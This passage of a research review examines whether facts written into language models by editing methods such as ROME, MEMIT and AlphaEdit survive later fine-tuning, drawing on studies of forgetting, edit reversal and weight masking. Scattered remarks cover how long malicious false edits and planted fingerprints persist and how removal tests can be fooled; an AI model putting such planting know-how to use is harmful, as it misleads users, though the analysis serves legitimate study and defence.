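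The parallel with facts is limited, because the model could already do this kind of reasoning. When Sheikh taught the model a made-up skill it lacked, the copy trained on fresh solutions lost the most in later training. An edit also adds something the model lacked, so this work can't show that repetition is what weakens edits. It does show that a high score before further training is poor evidence of durability.

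### Facts taught by ordinary fine-tuning

Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, found that models often forget facts taught by ordinary training too. Edits may therefore not fade because of something peculiar to editing. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Mistral 7B on sets of 2,000 facts that the models did not know, until the models answered all of them correctly. One set came from trivia questions, one came from questions about obscure people and things, and a third consisted of random pairs of eight-character strings. The researchers then trained the models on other data and tested the original facts again.

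After later training on conversation, code or mathematics, accuracy fell from 100% to an average across five datasets of 57.9% for the trivia, 58.4% for the obscure facts and 38.9% for the random strings. Later training on further facts usually did more damage, and after training on one such dataset, only 2% to 8% of the original answers remained.

UltraChat, a dataset of conversations, is the closest match to the instruction tuning in Wen and Zhang's experiment. After training on it, the models retained 67.6% of the trivia, 48.5% of the obscure facts and 66.6% of the strings. Retention was within this range for single-layer edits (63.4%), below it for ROME's edits (37.4%) and above it for pretrained facts (about 82%). The comparison is loose because the two studies differ in number of facts, length of training and scoring. But it suggests that single-layer edits fade about as much as other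 newly taught facts, and that ROME's edits have some further weakness.

Recency can't be the whole explanation, because how a fact is taught also matters. Chen and colleagues mixed random sequences of words into the training that taught the strings and left the later training unchanged. Average retention after later training on conversation, code and mathematics rose from 38.9% to 77.9%. Mixing in ordinary text raised it only to 52.2%, and lowered retention after later training on other facts from 13.5% to 8.4%. Chen and colleagues also examined what the model would answer from each layer, and found that successful mixing led it to store facts in earlier layers than usual and spread them over more layers. ROME, by contrast, writes a fact into a single layer.

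Forgotten facts may also remain in the weights. When the later training on conversation, code or mathematics included a tenth of the original facts, average accuracy on all of them was 83.9%, compared with 40.1% without the repeated facts. The repeated facts can account for at most 10 percentage points of that accuracy, so the model must also have answered at least 82% of the others correctly. Chen and colleagues infer that the model had stored these associations but could not retrieve them. But the repeated facts were present throughout the later training, so they may have prevented the loss instead of reversing it.

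### New facts also fade during pretraining

Research on pretraining suggests why facts that a model already knows look so stable. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model, and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, and others ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or in paraphrase. Each appearance quickly raised the log-probability of the facts in the passage, but the gain shrank as training continued on other text.

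They measured how much of the gain was left with a ratio:

R(t) = (ℓ(t) − ℓ(before)) / (ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before)).

Here ℓ is the log-probability of the right words, and t is the number of steps since it peaked after the last appearance. R is 1 at the peak and 0 when the gain has disappeared. In OLMo with seven billion weights, R fell roughly along a straight line when plotted against log t:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a log(t₂ / t₁).

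Each doubling of the time since the peak thus removes the same share of the original gain, and most of the loss comes early. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, though the formula describes a logarithmic decline. The gain also faded faster when they cut the batch size, the number of text sequences used for each update, from 2,048 to 128. Fine-tuning tends to use small batches, and Wen and Zhang used 64 to 256 examples per batch.

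Chang and colleagues infer that a model learns a fact in pretraining only if it is trained on the fact again before losing the probability gained from the previous exposure. Facts that appear too rarely never become probable enough to be the model's answer. *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) also treats the loss of facts about particular entities as a problem that occurs during pretraining.

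Testing only pretrained facts that the model knows confidently biases the comparison with edited facts. A fact that a model knows well at the end of pretraining has probably appeared many times in the data and survived long stretches of training on other text. The confidence filter excludes facts that the model saw but did not retain. Edits have not been filtered this way, since fine-tuning is the first further training they go through. A fairer comparison would match edits with facts that appeared only a few times, shortly before pretraining ended.

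### Pretrained facts are not immune

Facts that a model recalls reliably can also fade, especially when later fine-tuning teaches new facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it could not. They tested it on other facts that it had recalled correctly with every prompt they tried before fine-tuning. Accuracy on these facts first rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When the fine-tuning data contained only facts the model could already recall, accuracy stayed high and ended at 95.8%.

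The damage depended on how much the new facts resembled the old ones. Training on invented places with city-like names made the model give wrong answers about real cities. When the invented places had random identifiers instead of names, the model lost almost none of the old facts, even after training on a million new ones.

Wen and Zhang's pretrained facts had an easier test, because removing related text took out much of the material that could have interfered with them. One of the four kinds of training for GPT-2 XL did teach the model 3,000 facts it had got wrong, and pretrained facts still stayed at about 80%. But that training stopped once the model got just over 70% of a sample of the new facts right, while Kaplan and colleagues continued until their model had learned nearly all of its new facts.

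Studies of other material also show that pretrained facts can be lost. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tracked a model's knowledge of the codes that identify terms in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions. Codes the model knew before fine-tuning were 90% less likely to be lost if they were included in the training data than if they were left out. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues tested five Llama models on questions to be answered from memory. Models fine-tuned on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse than models fine-tuned on 240.

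Even a large loss of recall may be temporary. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small transformer on two sets of invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new people whose biographies overlapped with only one of the sets. Recall of the other set quickly collapsed. It partly recovered while training continued on the new people alone, then declined again more slowly. A single test after fine-tuning could therefore make the same facts look fragile or durable, depending on its timing.

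### Does varied wording make a fact last?

Wen and Zhang suggest that pretrained facts last because the model was trained on many phrasings of them, whereas an edit usually relies on one phrasing and changes only certain layers. They did not test the effect of phrasing, but other experiments have.

In pretraining, varied wording slows forgetting a little. Chang and colleagues examined three stages of OLMo's pretraining. At the middle stage, the decay rate (a) for sentences taken from the passages was 0.25 after exact repeats and 0.21 after paraphrases. For reworded sentences, the rates were 0.25 and 0.23, and at the latest stage they were equal. Exact repeats produced a larger initial gain, but by the end of the experiment the two methods had left the model with similar gains.

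O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, found a much larger effect, but the wording of the tested fact did not cause it. They taught a four-billion-weight Qwen3 model twenty invented facts, training a new LoRA adapter for each fact and merging it into the weights before starting the next. After all twenty, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts when every fact had been taught as one sentence repeated in two formats, compared with 46% when every fact had been taught through 24 varied examples.

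This could mean that varied examples make a fact robust, or that they make later training less destructive. To find out, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact followed by ten others, and varied the wording of the early fact and the later ones independently:

| | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| **Early fact repeated** | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| **Early fact varied** | 7.8% | 44.2% |

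Accuracy here is the percentage of questions about the early fact that the model still answered correctly. Varying the phrasing of the later facts raised accuracy by 37.6 points on average. Varying the phrasing of the early fact had no clear effect (−2.4 points, 95% interval −9.2 to 4.1). This is evidence against the idea that using more phrasings for an edit would make it last much longer.

The size of the later updates may matter more to this result than their wording, because training on one repeated sentence changed the weights more than training on varied examples. The model also kept traces of facts it could no longer use. After twenty repeated-sentence updates, it failed every question about 54 of the early facts, counted over three runs. The original statements of these facts still kept a median of 69% of the log-probability gain from when the model learned them. Most of the wrong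 answers contained material from facts taught later, which suggests that newer facts interfered with older ones without erasing them.

O'Neill and colleagues did not use ROME or any other locate-then-edit method, and their later training only taught more facts. They also trained on their varied examples in one short stretch of 24 steps. Adding phrasings to an edit does not reproduce pretraining, where a fact recurs over a long period with other text in between. Each recurrence can restore what the model has lost since the last one.

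## How fast does an edited fact fade, and does the old fact return?

In studies that tracked edited facts through fine-tuning, the new answer lost most of its probability early on, and the model usually gave a third answer rather than the original. But researchers can often still recover the original fact from an edited model, at least before fine-tuning.

Few studies follow edits over time, since most test a model only once before fine-tuning and once after. *ForgetBench* (2026) tracks individual edits, but as later edits are made rather than during fine-tuning. The evidence on speed therefore comes mainly from Wen and Zhang, who used ROME on GPT-2 XL.

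### One edit through training

Wen and Zhang recorded the three most probable tokens after "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" while they fine-tuned the edited model on web text:

| Stage | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | Microsoft 25.8% | Nokia 20.1% | the 10.7% |
| After the edit | Apple 99.2% | Nokia 0.4% | Google 0.1% |
| 0.4 epochs | Apple 29.7% | Intel 17.9% | Nokia 0.4% |
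| 0.8 epochs | Intel 18.3% | Apple 12.6% | IBM 5.6% |
| 1.2 epochs | Intel 17.0% | Nokia 5.1% | Apple 4.9% |
| 1.6 epochs | Intel 25.4% | Nokia 21.0% | Google 10.6% |
| 2.0 epochs | Intel 24.7% | Nokia 14.7% | Google 8.0% |

Nokia's 0.4% after 0.4 epochs looks like a misprint. If it were right, the remaining 52% of the probability would have to be spread over at least 130 tokens.

Apple's probability fell by almost 70 percentage points in the first 0.4 epochs, which is only about 94 updates (the training set had 60,000 texts in batches of 256). The early drop is just as clear in log-odds, which don't exaggerate changes in the middle of the scale. They fell by 5.7 over the same period, then by 1.1 and 1.0 in the next two intervals.

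After 1.6 epochs Apple was no longer among the top three answers, but its percentage may not have fallen any further. The third-ranked answer had only 4.9% at 1.2 epochs and 10.6% at 1.6, so Apple could have dropped out because Nokia and Google rose.

The edit had pushed Microsoft's probability below 0.1%, and Microsoft never returned to the top three answers. After two epochs its probability was at most 8.0%, less than a third of what it had been before the edit. Intel's probability ended up nearly as high as Microsoft's had been before the edit.

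In this example, Microsoft originally led Nokia by only 5.7 points, too little to pass the main experiment's confidence filter. The model was therefore less confident in this fact than in those included in the averages.

The choice of training text may also have made Microsoft less likely to return as the answer. The researchers removed texts that contained the true answer, so the fine-tuning data could mention Intel but presumably not Microsoft. This can't be the main reason old answers don't return, though, because unedited models went through similarly filtered training and still gave about four fifths of their original answers. Something about the edit, or its combination with fine-tuning, must suppress the old answer.

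### The average over fifty edits

Wen and Zhang also averaged the probabilities over all 50 of their ROME edits, again with GPT-2 XL and web text. They sorted the possible first tokens into the edited answer, the original answer, related words and everything else. Related words are in the same category as the answer, such as "violin" if the answer is "piano".

The edited answer's probability fell quickly and then levelled off. The probability of related words rose quickly before levelling off, while that of the original answer stayed low throughout. The model's sentences therefore remained fluent and plausible but were usually false. Wen and Zhang found that the original answer was unlikely to return with any of the three editors they compared.

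The plateau is an average, so it could mean that every edit keeps a little of its probability, or that a few edits survive intact while the rest disappear. It may also not be a true plateau. Chang and colleagues found that facts a model has just learned in pretraining fade along a logarithmic curve, and over a short run such a curve can look flat after its first steep drop.

The comparison between related words and the original answer is also uneven, because it compares a whole category with one word. If the original answer is France, England, Brazil and every other country count as related. Their combined probability can be high even when France is more probable than any one of them.

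### What replaces an erased edit

Cheng and colleagues looked by hand at what models answered before editing, after editing and after fine-tuning. They print three examples of erased edits:

| Prompt | Original answer | Edited answer | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laurent Cars was employed in | Paris | Philadelphia | London |
| Savdhaan India @ 11, formulated in | India | Poland | India |
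| Which family does Ramalinaceae belong to? | Lamiales | Lecanorales | Ramalinaceae |

In the first example, one city replaces another, which fits the pattern in Wen and Zhang's averages. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a model often falls back on a more common word of a similar kind instead of its original answer. In the second example, the original answer, India, returns, but it is also part of the programme's name. The third answer repeats a word from the question. The fine-tuned model may have copied both answers from the prompt, so the return of India is weak evidence that the model recovered the original fact.

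Cheng and colleagues also suggest that edits last better when the new answer is a common word. Their stable edits include ones with the targets English, Islam and piano, while an edit with the target Lecanorales, an order of lichens, was erased. This is plausible, because common words appear in many contexts and fine-tuning may keep reinforcing them. But edits with the targets Poland and Philadelphia were also erased, and neither word is rare. One edit, which changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English, is listed both as stable and as working only after fine-tuning. Word frequency can't explain that difference, because the target is the same in both cases.

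Common targets are also easy to guess. A model that has lost an edit may still answer "English" when asked about someone's language, which would make the edit look stable.

The London case shows that a model need not return to the old fact when an edit is erased, but hand-picked examples can't show how often each outcome occurs or what causes it. Cheng and colleagues don't report how they chose the examples or give survival rates for common and rare words. A proper test would count how often each target occurs in a large body of text and compare survival above the floor across thousands of edits.

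### Edits that work only after fine-tuning

Some edits fail at first and pass after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues made 1,000 zsRE edits to GPT-2 XL with MEMIT, and full fine-tuning on commonsense questions then raised efficacy from 77.85% to 81.22%, so more edits must have begun to pass than begun to fail.

They explain this by conflicts between edits made in one batch. One edit may raise the probability of "English" for Darrieux, while another, meant to make "Russian" the answer for somebody else, lowers the probability of "English" as a side effect. If fine-tuning erases the second edit, the first can start to work. This can happen with MEMIT because it fits all the facts in a batch together.

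However, the Darrieux example has a simpler explanation. After editing, the model gave her mother tongue as the United States, which isn't a language. Fine-tuning may just have led it back to answering with a language, and English is the obvious guess. The other published example is harder to explain this way. The edit was meant to change Symeon of Polotsk's native language from Russian to French, but the edited model still answered Russian and switched to French only after fine-tuning.

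One could test this explanation by taking each edit that started working late and making it alone in a fresh copy of the model. If conflicts had blocked the edit, it should work immediately. Cheng and colleagues don't report such a test.

### Fading and reverting are different outcomes

An edit has faded when the model no longer gives the new answer, and it has reverted only if the model gives the old answer again. Wen and Zhang's retention rate and zsRE efficacy can show that an edit has faded but not whether it has reverted.

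CounterFact efficacy measures something between the fading of the edited fact and the return of the old one. An edit fails when the model gives the old object a higher probability than the new one, so every failure is a partial reversion, even if a third word is more probable than both.

By this weaker standard, old answers can return in large numbers. Cheng and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 100 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, and all of them passed. After full fine-tuning, only 19 still passed, so the old object ranked above the new one in the other 81. In Llama 2, 48 edits passed after the same procedure, which is close to chance and so isn't good evidence that the old facts returned.

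These results are compatible with Wen and Zhang's, because Paris can become more probable than Philadelphia while London becomes more probable than both. The studies also used different editors and training data, and Cheng and colleagues don't report how often the old object became the model's top answer again.

### Is the original fact still in the edited model?

Wen and Zhang take the low probability of the original answers as a sign that ROME erases the previous knowledge well. But a fact can stay in a model's weights without appearing in its answers. Three studies have tried to recover the original answers from edited models.

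The simplest way to reverse an edit is to make a second edit in the opposite direction. *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing* (Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori, 2026) tests this with ROME and MEMIT in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. After the second edit, the old answer was again more probable than the new one in 98.9% to 99.9% of cases. Since the second edit writes the old answer into the model, this doesn't show that the original memory had survived.

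Reversing an edit doesn't fully restore the model's earlier behaviour. The clearest case is single-layer fine-tuning in GPT-J, which Caddeo and colleagues tested alongside ROME and MEMIT. Neighbourhood success was 10.2% after the first edit and 99.3% after the reversal, compared with 78% to 84% after reversals with ROME and MEMIT. Neighbouring prompts have the same answer as the original fact, so a model that gives that answer too readily after the reversal will score very well on them.

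Better evidence comes from methods that remove an edit without knowing what the old answer was. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, used only the edited weights. They split the edited matrix Ŵ into a sum of simple parts by singular value decomposition:

Ŵ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part is a column uᵢ multiplied by a row vᵢᵀ, and its singular value σᵢ gives its size. The parts run from largest to smallest. ROME adds a single strong column-times-row change to the matrix, so much of the edit should end up in the first few parts. Youssef and colleagues deleted the first k parts and kept the rest. They then checked whether the model's next token matched that of the original, unedited model. The best results for 310 separate ROME edits were:

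| Model | Parts deleted | Matches the original model | Still gives the edited answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

In GPT-J, about 18% of the edits led to an answer that was neither the original nor the edited one. As with fine-tuning, removing the edited answer was easier than restoring the original.

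The figures are somewhat optimistic because Youssef and colleagues chose the best k for each model using results on the same edits. A match also doesn't always mean that the model recalled a fact. For the prompt "Last Comic Standing was released on", the original and repaired models both continued with "DVD", which counted as a match even though it isn't a broadcaster.

AlphaEdit's changes were harder to isolate. The best results came from deleting 475 parts in GPT-2 XL, which restored 81% of the original outputs, and 2,162 parts in Llama 3, which restored 64%. Youssef and colleagues attribute this difficulty to AlphaEdit's projection, which makes edits less prominent in the matrix.

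Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for a single change that would undo many different edits. They trained a mask of ones and zeros that keeps some of the edited matrix's weights and sets the others to zero. They trained it to make the original answer more probable than the edited one, while zeroing few weights and keeping the model's other predictions close to those of the unedited model. For ROME, they trained one mask per model on 3,000 CounterFact edits, then applied it to 1,700 edits not used in training. For MEMIT, they used 1,000 edits for training and another 1,000 for testing.

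Across three models and both editors, the masks made the original answer more probable than the new one in 68% to 82% of the unseen edits, compared with at most 7.2% before masking. The model's top answer matched the unedited model's in 60% to 78% of cases. For edits involving kinds of relation absent from the training, ROME's masks reversed 77% in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama 3.2.

A mask can only delete weights, and its training did not include the facts used in the test. It could hardly have supplied the right answers itself, so much of the information must still have been in the network. This is plausible because ROME changes only one layer, and other layers may hold traces of the same fact.

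Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts instead of overwriting them. In their account, the edit writes an unusually strong signal into the hidden state, and attention in later layers picks up so much of it that the model cannot produce the original answer. When they kept the weights masked during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They infer that edits need this mechanism, but more than a third still worked, so edits must be able to succeed in other ways.

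A model can also retain both the old and new answers after ordinary training. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that after continued fine-tuning on an updated fact, a model can give the new answer when it writes freely but accept both answers as correct when asked to check them.

None of the three reversal studies fine-tuned its models after editing them, so they don't explain why the original answer, if it is still in the weights, so rarely comes back in Wen and Zhang's experiments. Fine-tuning may weaken an edit enough that Apple is no longer the top answer but still leave Microsoft partly suppressed. Or it may change other layers that the model needs to retrieve Microsoft. Applying a mask to an edited model after fine-tuning would help to separate these possibilities. If Microsoft then returned, it would mean that the fact had survived and only the remains of the edit were suppressing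 it.

Fine-tuning a model to remove a planted falsehood may make the planted answer fade without bringing back the true one. A test that looks only for the planted answer may then pass even though the model has replaced it with another false one.

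## Does it matter what the model is fine-tuned on, and how hard?

The kind of training data seems to matter a good deal. Training on other facts often damages edits the most, although edits made with ROME survived it better than edits made with other methods. Longer training and higher learning rates probably erase more edits, but nobody appears to have published a controlled test of either on factual edits.

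### Four kinds of training data

Wen and Zhang gave edited copies of GPT-2 XL four kinds of further training. The learning rate in this table sets how far each update moves the weights:

| Training data | Examples | Learning rate | Examples per update | Training stops when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 60,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 256 | loss falls below 3.1 |
| True CounterFact statements | 3,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 256 | accuracy passes 70% |
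| Film reviews | 25,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 64 | accuracy passes 95% |
| Instructions with responses | 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 64 | loss falls below 1.7 |

The paper's main text gives 2.5 instead of 1.7 for the last threshold, so the length of the instruction tuning is uncertain. Unlike the other tasks, the film-review task adds a small classifier to the model's final hidden state, and training targets the correct verdict on each review, so the model never has to predict a word.

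ROME's edits survived best when the model was later fine-tuned on the CounterFact statements, although they were among the worst at surviving fine-tuning on the other three tasks. Edits made with single-layer fine-tuning or MALMEN survived poorly after fine-tuning on the statements.

Wen and Zhang suggest that the format of the text explains this. They think ROME trains the model to handle information in the format of CounterFact prompts, so further training in that format preserves the edit, while training in other formats damages it.

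This explanation does not by itself account for why only ROME benefits. All the editors used the same prompts, so if a matching format protects edits, it should have protected the single-layer and MALMEN edits as well.

The tasks also differed in number of updates and learning rate, not only in format. One pass over the 3,000 statements takes only 12 updates, compared with 234 for the web text, and the learning rate was less than half as high. In the Windows Mobile example, training on web text ran for two passes, or about 470 updates. Training on the statements would have needed 40 passes to match that. ROME's edits may therefore have lasted because the training was short and its learning rate was low. But the other editors' edits went through the same training, so something else must have harmed them, possibly interference from the new facts.

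An experiment could separate these explanations by fine-tuning on the same 3,000 facts, presented as statements, as questions with answers, or as sentences within longer paragraphs, for the same number of updates each time. Some edits would need to be written with statement prompts and others with questions. If format matters, edits should last longest when the later training uses the format they were written in. If interference between facts matters more, edits should be lost at similar rates whatever format the training uses.

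### HotpotQA and commonsense questions

Cheng and colleagues mostly fine-tuned their edited models on commonsense questions, in seven multiple-choice sets and one yes-or-no set. For six configurations, they also tried HotpotQA, a set of questions that require the model to combine several facts. They kept the training settings the same. The table gives efficacy at each stage, in percent:

| Model, edits and adapter | Before fine-tuning | After commonsense | After HotpotQA |
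|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 100 MEMIT edits, zsRE, DoRA | 99.07 | 89.87 | 75.56 |
| GPT-2 XL, 10,000 AlphaEdit edits, CounterFact, LoRA | 92.94 | 53.91 | 41.56 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1,000 MEMIT edits, zsRE, DoRA | 77.85 | 45.18 | 39.84 |
| Llama 2, 100 MEMIT edits, zsRE, DoRA | 86.03 | 76.30 | 72.76 |
| Llama 2, 10,000 MEMIT edits, CounterFact, LoRA | 86.96 | 70.18 | 68.00 |
| GPT-J, 1,000 MEMIT edits, CounterFact, LoRA | 100.00 | 99.70 | 100.00 |

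In the first row, fine-tuning on HotpotQA lowered the model's score by 23.5 points, and fine-tuning on the commonsense questions lowered it by 9.2. Cheng and colleagues infer that knowledge-rich data may damage edits more, and say this needs further analysis.

They describe the pattern as consistent, but the last row shows the opposite. The fourth row probably does too, because its commonsense score of 76.30 is the LoRA result in their main table. The DoRA result there is 72.00, slightly below the HotpotQA score. The last row's commonsense score also seems to belong to a different editor, AlphaEdit. The main results imply a score of 99.00 for MEMIT, which is still below HotpotQA's 100.

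The other two scores are better evidence for their conclusion. Paraphrase success was lower after fine-tuning on HotpotQA in all six configurations, by 10 points on average, and neighbourhood success was higher in all six, by about 8. One would expect both differences if HotpotQA removed more of each edit, including its unwanted effects on similar facts.

It is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to chance, because Cheng and colleagues don't report how much the edit scores varied between runs. When they repeated some of their fine-tuning with different random seeds, the models' average scores on the new tasks differed by 3.7 to 5.4 points. If the edit scores varied about as much, only the gaps in the first two rows would be clearly larger than that variation.

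Even a real gap could have causes other than the knowledge in HotpotQA. With the same settings, datasets of different sizes can give different numbers of updates per pass. The answer format also differs, since multiple-choice questions train a model to pick an option, while HotpotQA trains it to write a short answer.

This last difference counts against the format explanation. HotpotQA's open questions are more like zsRE's than multiple-choice questions are, so if a similar format protected edits, HotpotQA should have done less harm to the zsRE edits in GPT-J, but it did much more. The comparison isn't decisive because the edits came from MEMIT, not ROME, though the two methods are closely related.

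### Training on other facts

The best evidence that factual training data is especially harmful comes from the facts that Chen and colleagues taught by ordinary fine-tuning. For Llama 3, the table shows the percentage of these facts that the model still answered correctly after later training on four factual datasets, with an average for the five datasets of conversation, code and mathematics:

| Facts taught first | New facts from the same source | LAMA | EntityQuestions | WebQA | Average, non-factual data |
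|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 0.5 | 2.1 | 17.4 | 33.8 | 38.9 |
| Obscure facts | 49.8 | 7.7 | 57.8 | 72.5 | 58.4 |
| Trivia | 45.6 | 4.3 | 40.5 | 68.6 | 57.9 |

On average, fine-tuning on factual data reduced retention more than fine-tuning on non-factual data did, by 25 points for the strings, 11 for the obscure facts and 18 for the trivia. But WebQA, which is factual, did less damage to the trivia than most of the non-factual datasets. The non-factual datasets also varied widely. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, left only 9.4% of the trivia, while MATH, a set of harder problems, left 87.6%.

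The GSM8K result is also unstable. Chen and colleagues ran a separate experiment on repeating old facts during later training, and its no-repetition condition should match the original one. In that condition, the model kept 57.6% of the trivia after training on GSM8K, while the results for the other datasets were within about 8 points of the original ones.

The overall pattern holds without these extremes. Leaving out LAMA (the most harmful factual dataset) and GSM8K still gives gaps of 25, 8 and 18 points.

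The pattern is weaker with Mistral. It retained about the same share of the strings after fine-tuning on factual and non-factual data (15.0% and 16.8%). After factual data, it retained fewer of the obscure facts (82.9%, compared with 96.8%) but more of the trivia (83.2%, compared with 75.3%). GSM8K alone caused the reversal for trivia, since it left only 4.8% of the trivia, while the other four non-factual datasets left an average of 93%.

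Chen and colleagues warn that their factual and non-factual datasets differ in other ways that they did not control. They also tested facts that Llama 3 knew before any fine-tuning, and neither kind of training was consistently worse for these. After factual training, the model retained an average of 30% of the known obscure facts and 26% of the known trivia, compared with 24% and 37% after non-factual training. Factual training may therefore be especially harmful to recently taught facts.

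This fits the poor survival of single-layer and MALMEN edits after training on CounterFact statements, as single-layer edits are themselves facts taught by gradient descent. ROME's success under the same training remains unexplained.

The choice of fine-tuning data barely affects some edits. *FPEdit* (2025) used editing to write fingerprints, hidden marks that identify a model, into four models. After full fine-tuning on three different datasets, an average of 98.25% of the fingerprints still worked. Unlike ordinary facts, however, these fingerprints were chosen to last.

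### Format, subject and contradiction

Fine-tuning data can overlap with an edit in format, subject or claim. For example, one edit changes Gazi University's location from Ankara to Glasgow. A statement about where a shipping company has its headquarters shares the edit's format. An article about the university's medical school shares its subject, even if it never says where the university is. A sentence that places the university in Ankara contradicts the edit's claim.

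For edits, researchers have tested only whether it matters that the fine-tuning data shares the edits' format, and only through the confounded comparison of ROME with the other editors. Chen and colleagues partly tested overlap for taught facts, since one of their later datasets contained new facts from the same source and in the same format. That dataset damaged the random strings more than any other did, but it damaged the obscure facts and trivia far less than LAMA did, which came from another source. A shared format therefore had no consistent effect on the damage.

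Wen and Zhang ruled out the other two kinds of overlap by filtering their training data. For Windows Mobile, they removed even texts containing a word as common as "develop", which makes the data unlike anything a developer would use.

Cheng and colleagues describe no such filter, so their HotpotQA questions may mention some of the edited subjects. Even so, the largest gap is unlikely to be caused by training data contradicting the edits. It involved zsRE edits, which insert true answers, so accurate training data would tend to support them.

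For overlap in subject, the closest evidence concerns pretrained facts. Kaplan and colleagues had found that teaching a model about invented places harmed its knowledge of real cities only if the invented names looked like city names. To see whether the degree of resemblance mattered, they replaced one or two tokens in each city-like name with tokens from random identifiers. They taught the model 10,000 facts in each condition:

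| Invented names | Similarity to real cities inside the model | Loss of known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The loss grew steadily with the similarity between invented and real names, measured as the average cosine between the vectors the model forms for them before any fine-tuning. Changing the answers made almost no difference. With a million new facts, the model lost 38 to 41 points when the names were city-like and about 4 when they were random identifiers, whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or random labels.

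If edits behave the same way, training on other Turkish universities should damage an edit about Gazi University more than training on chemical compounds would, even if none of the text contradicts the edit. Nobody has run this test on edits, though it would be easy because CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts already supply similar subjects for each edit.

Fine-tuning on text that directly contradicts an edit is also untested, although it is probably common in practice. A CounterFact edit is false, so almost any accurate text about its subject will contradict it. Old fine-tuning data can also contradict a correction to an outdated fact, whereas more recent data may reinforce it. Results from filtered data therefore probably overestimate how well malicious false edits survive, and may underestimate how well true ones do.

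### Learning rate

Neither of the main studies of how edits hold up under fine-tuning varied the learning rate by itself. Cheng and colleagues tested 254 configurations, which differ in model, dataset, editor, number of edits and fine-tuning method. They cite the original LoRA and DoRA work for their training settings and don't state a learning rate. Wen and Zhang used two rates for GPT-2 XL, 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, but used the higher one only for web text. Comparing their results for web text and instructions therefore mixes the effect of the rate with that of the data.

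There is a theoretical reason to expect higher rates to do more harm. Kaplan and colleagues treat a model's facts as one shared store of keys and values, and derive an approximate probability that training on new facts makes the model forget an old one:

P(forget) ≈ g( m / (η√(S/d)) ).

Here m is the right answer's initial margin over the next-best answer, η is the learning rate, d is the number of dimensions in a key, and S is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old fact's key and each new fact's key. The function g is decreasing, so a larger margin makes forgetting less likely, while a higher learning rate or more overlap makes it more likely. Because S is under a square root, doubling the learning rate has the same effect as training on four times as many new facts with the same average squared overlap.

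Kaplan and colleagues intend the formula to predict which facts are at greater risk of being forgotten, not exact rates of forgetting. The formula also can't fully account for edits, because it implies that ROME's new answers should be durable, given their very large margins.

Experiments on other material also suggest that higher learning rates erase more. In *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026), raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ during later LoRA training erased more of the hidden watermark in image generators. Chen and colleagues trained Mistral at 10⁻⁵ and Llama 3 at 5 × 10⁻⁵, and Mistral kept about twice as much of the trivia and obscure facts after later factual training. But Mistral kept no more of the random strings, and the models differ in many other ways, so the learning rate may not be the reason.

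### Length of training

Longer training usually means more forgetting, though not at every stage. Kaplan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an instruction dataset, and tested its recall of 229 known facts after each of five passes. Recall rose from 82.1% before training to 86.9% after three passes, then fell to 79.5% after five, so an experiment with only three passes would have found that instruction tuning improves factual recall.

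Chen and colleagues wanted to cause as much forgetting as possible, so they used only 2,000 examples in each later dataset and kept training until the model had nearly memorised them. They note that non-factual training causes much less forgetting without this overfitting.

The two studies' results for pretrained facts suggest how much training length matters. After training on conversations, Llama 3 still recalled 47% of the obscure facts and 57% of the trivia it had known at the start. In Wen and Zhang's experiment, where instruction tuning stopped much sooner, pretrained facts stayed at about 82%. The studies also chose and scored their facts differently, so training length may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a survival rate from either study applies only to training of about the same intensity.

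### Adapter rank

The rank r of a LoRA adapter limits how complex a change it can make to a weight matrix. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model kept slightly more of its pretrained facts with a higher rank. After learning about 95% of a set of new facts, the model still recalled 81.4% of the facts it already knew with rank 16, 83.4% with rank 64, and 78.0% with full fine-tuning. A two-point gap between two ranks is too little to establish a trend, and the study did not test edited facts.

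A test of how adapter rank affects edit survival would also have to control the adapter's scale. Raising r from 16 to 64 with α unchanged cuts the multiplier α/r to a quarter of its original value, so any difference in survival could come from the smaller multiplier instead of the higher rank.

### What matched stopping points can show

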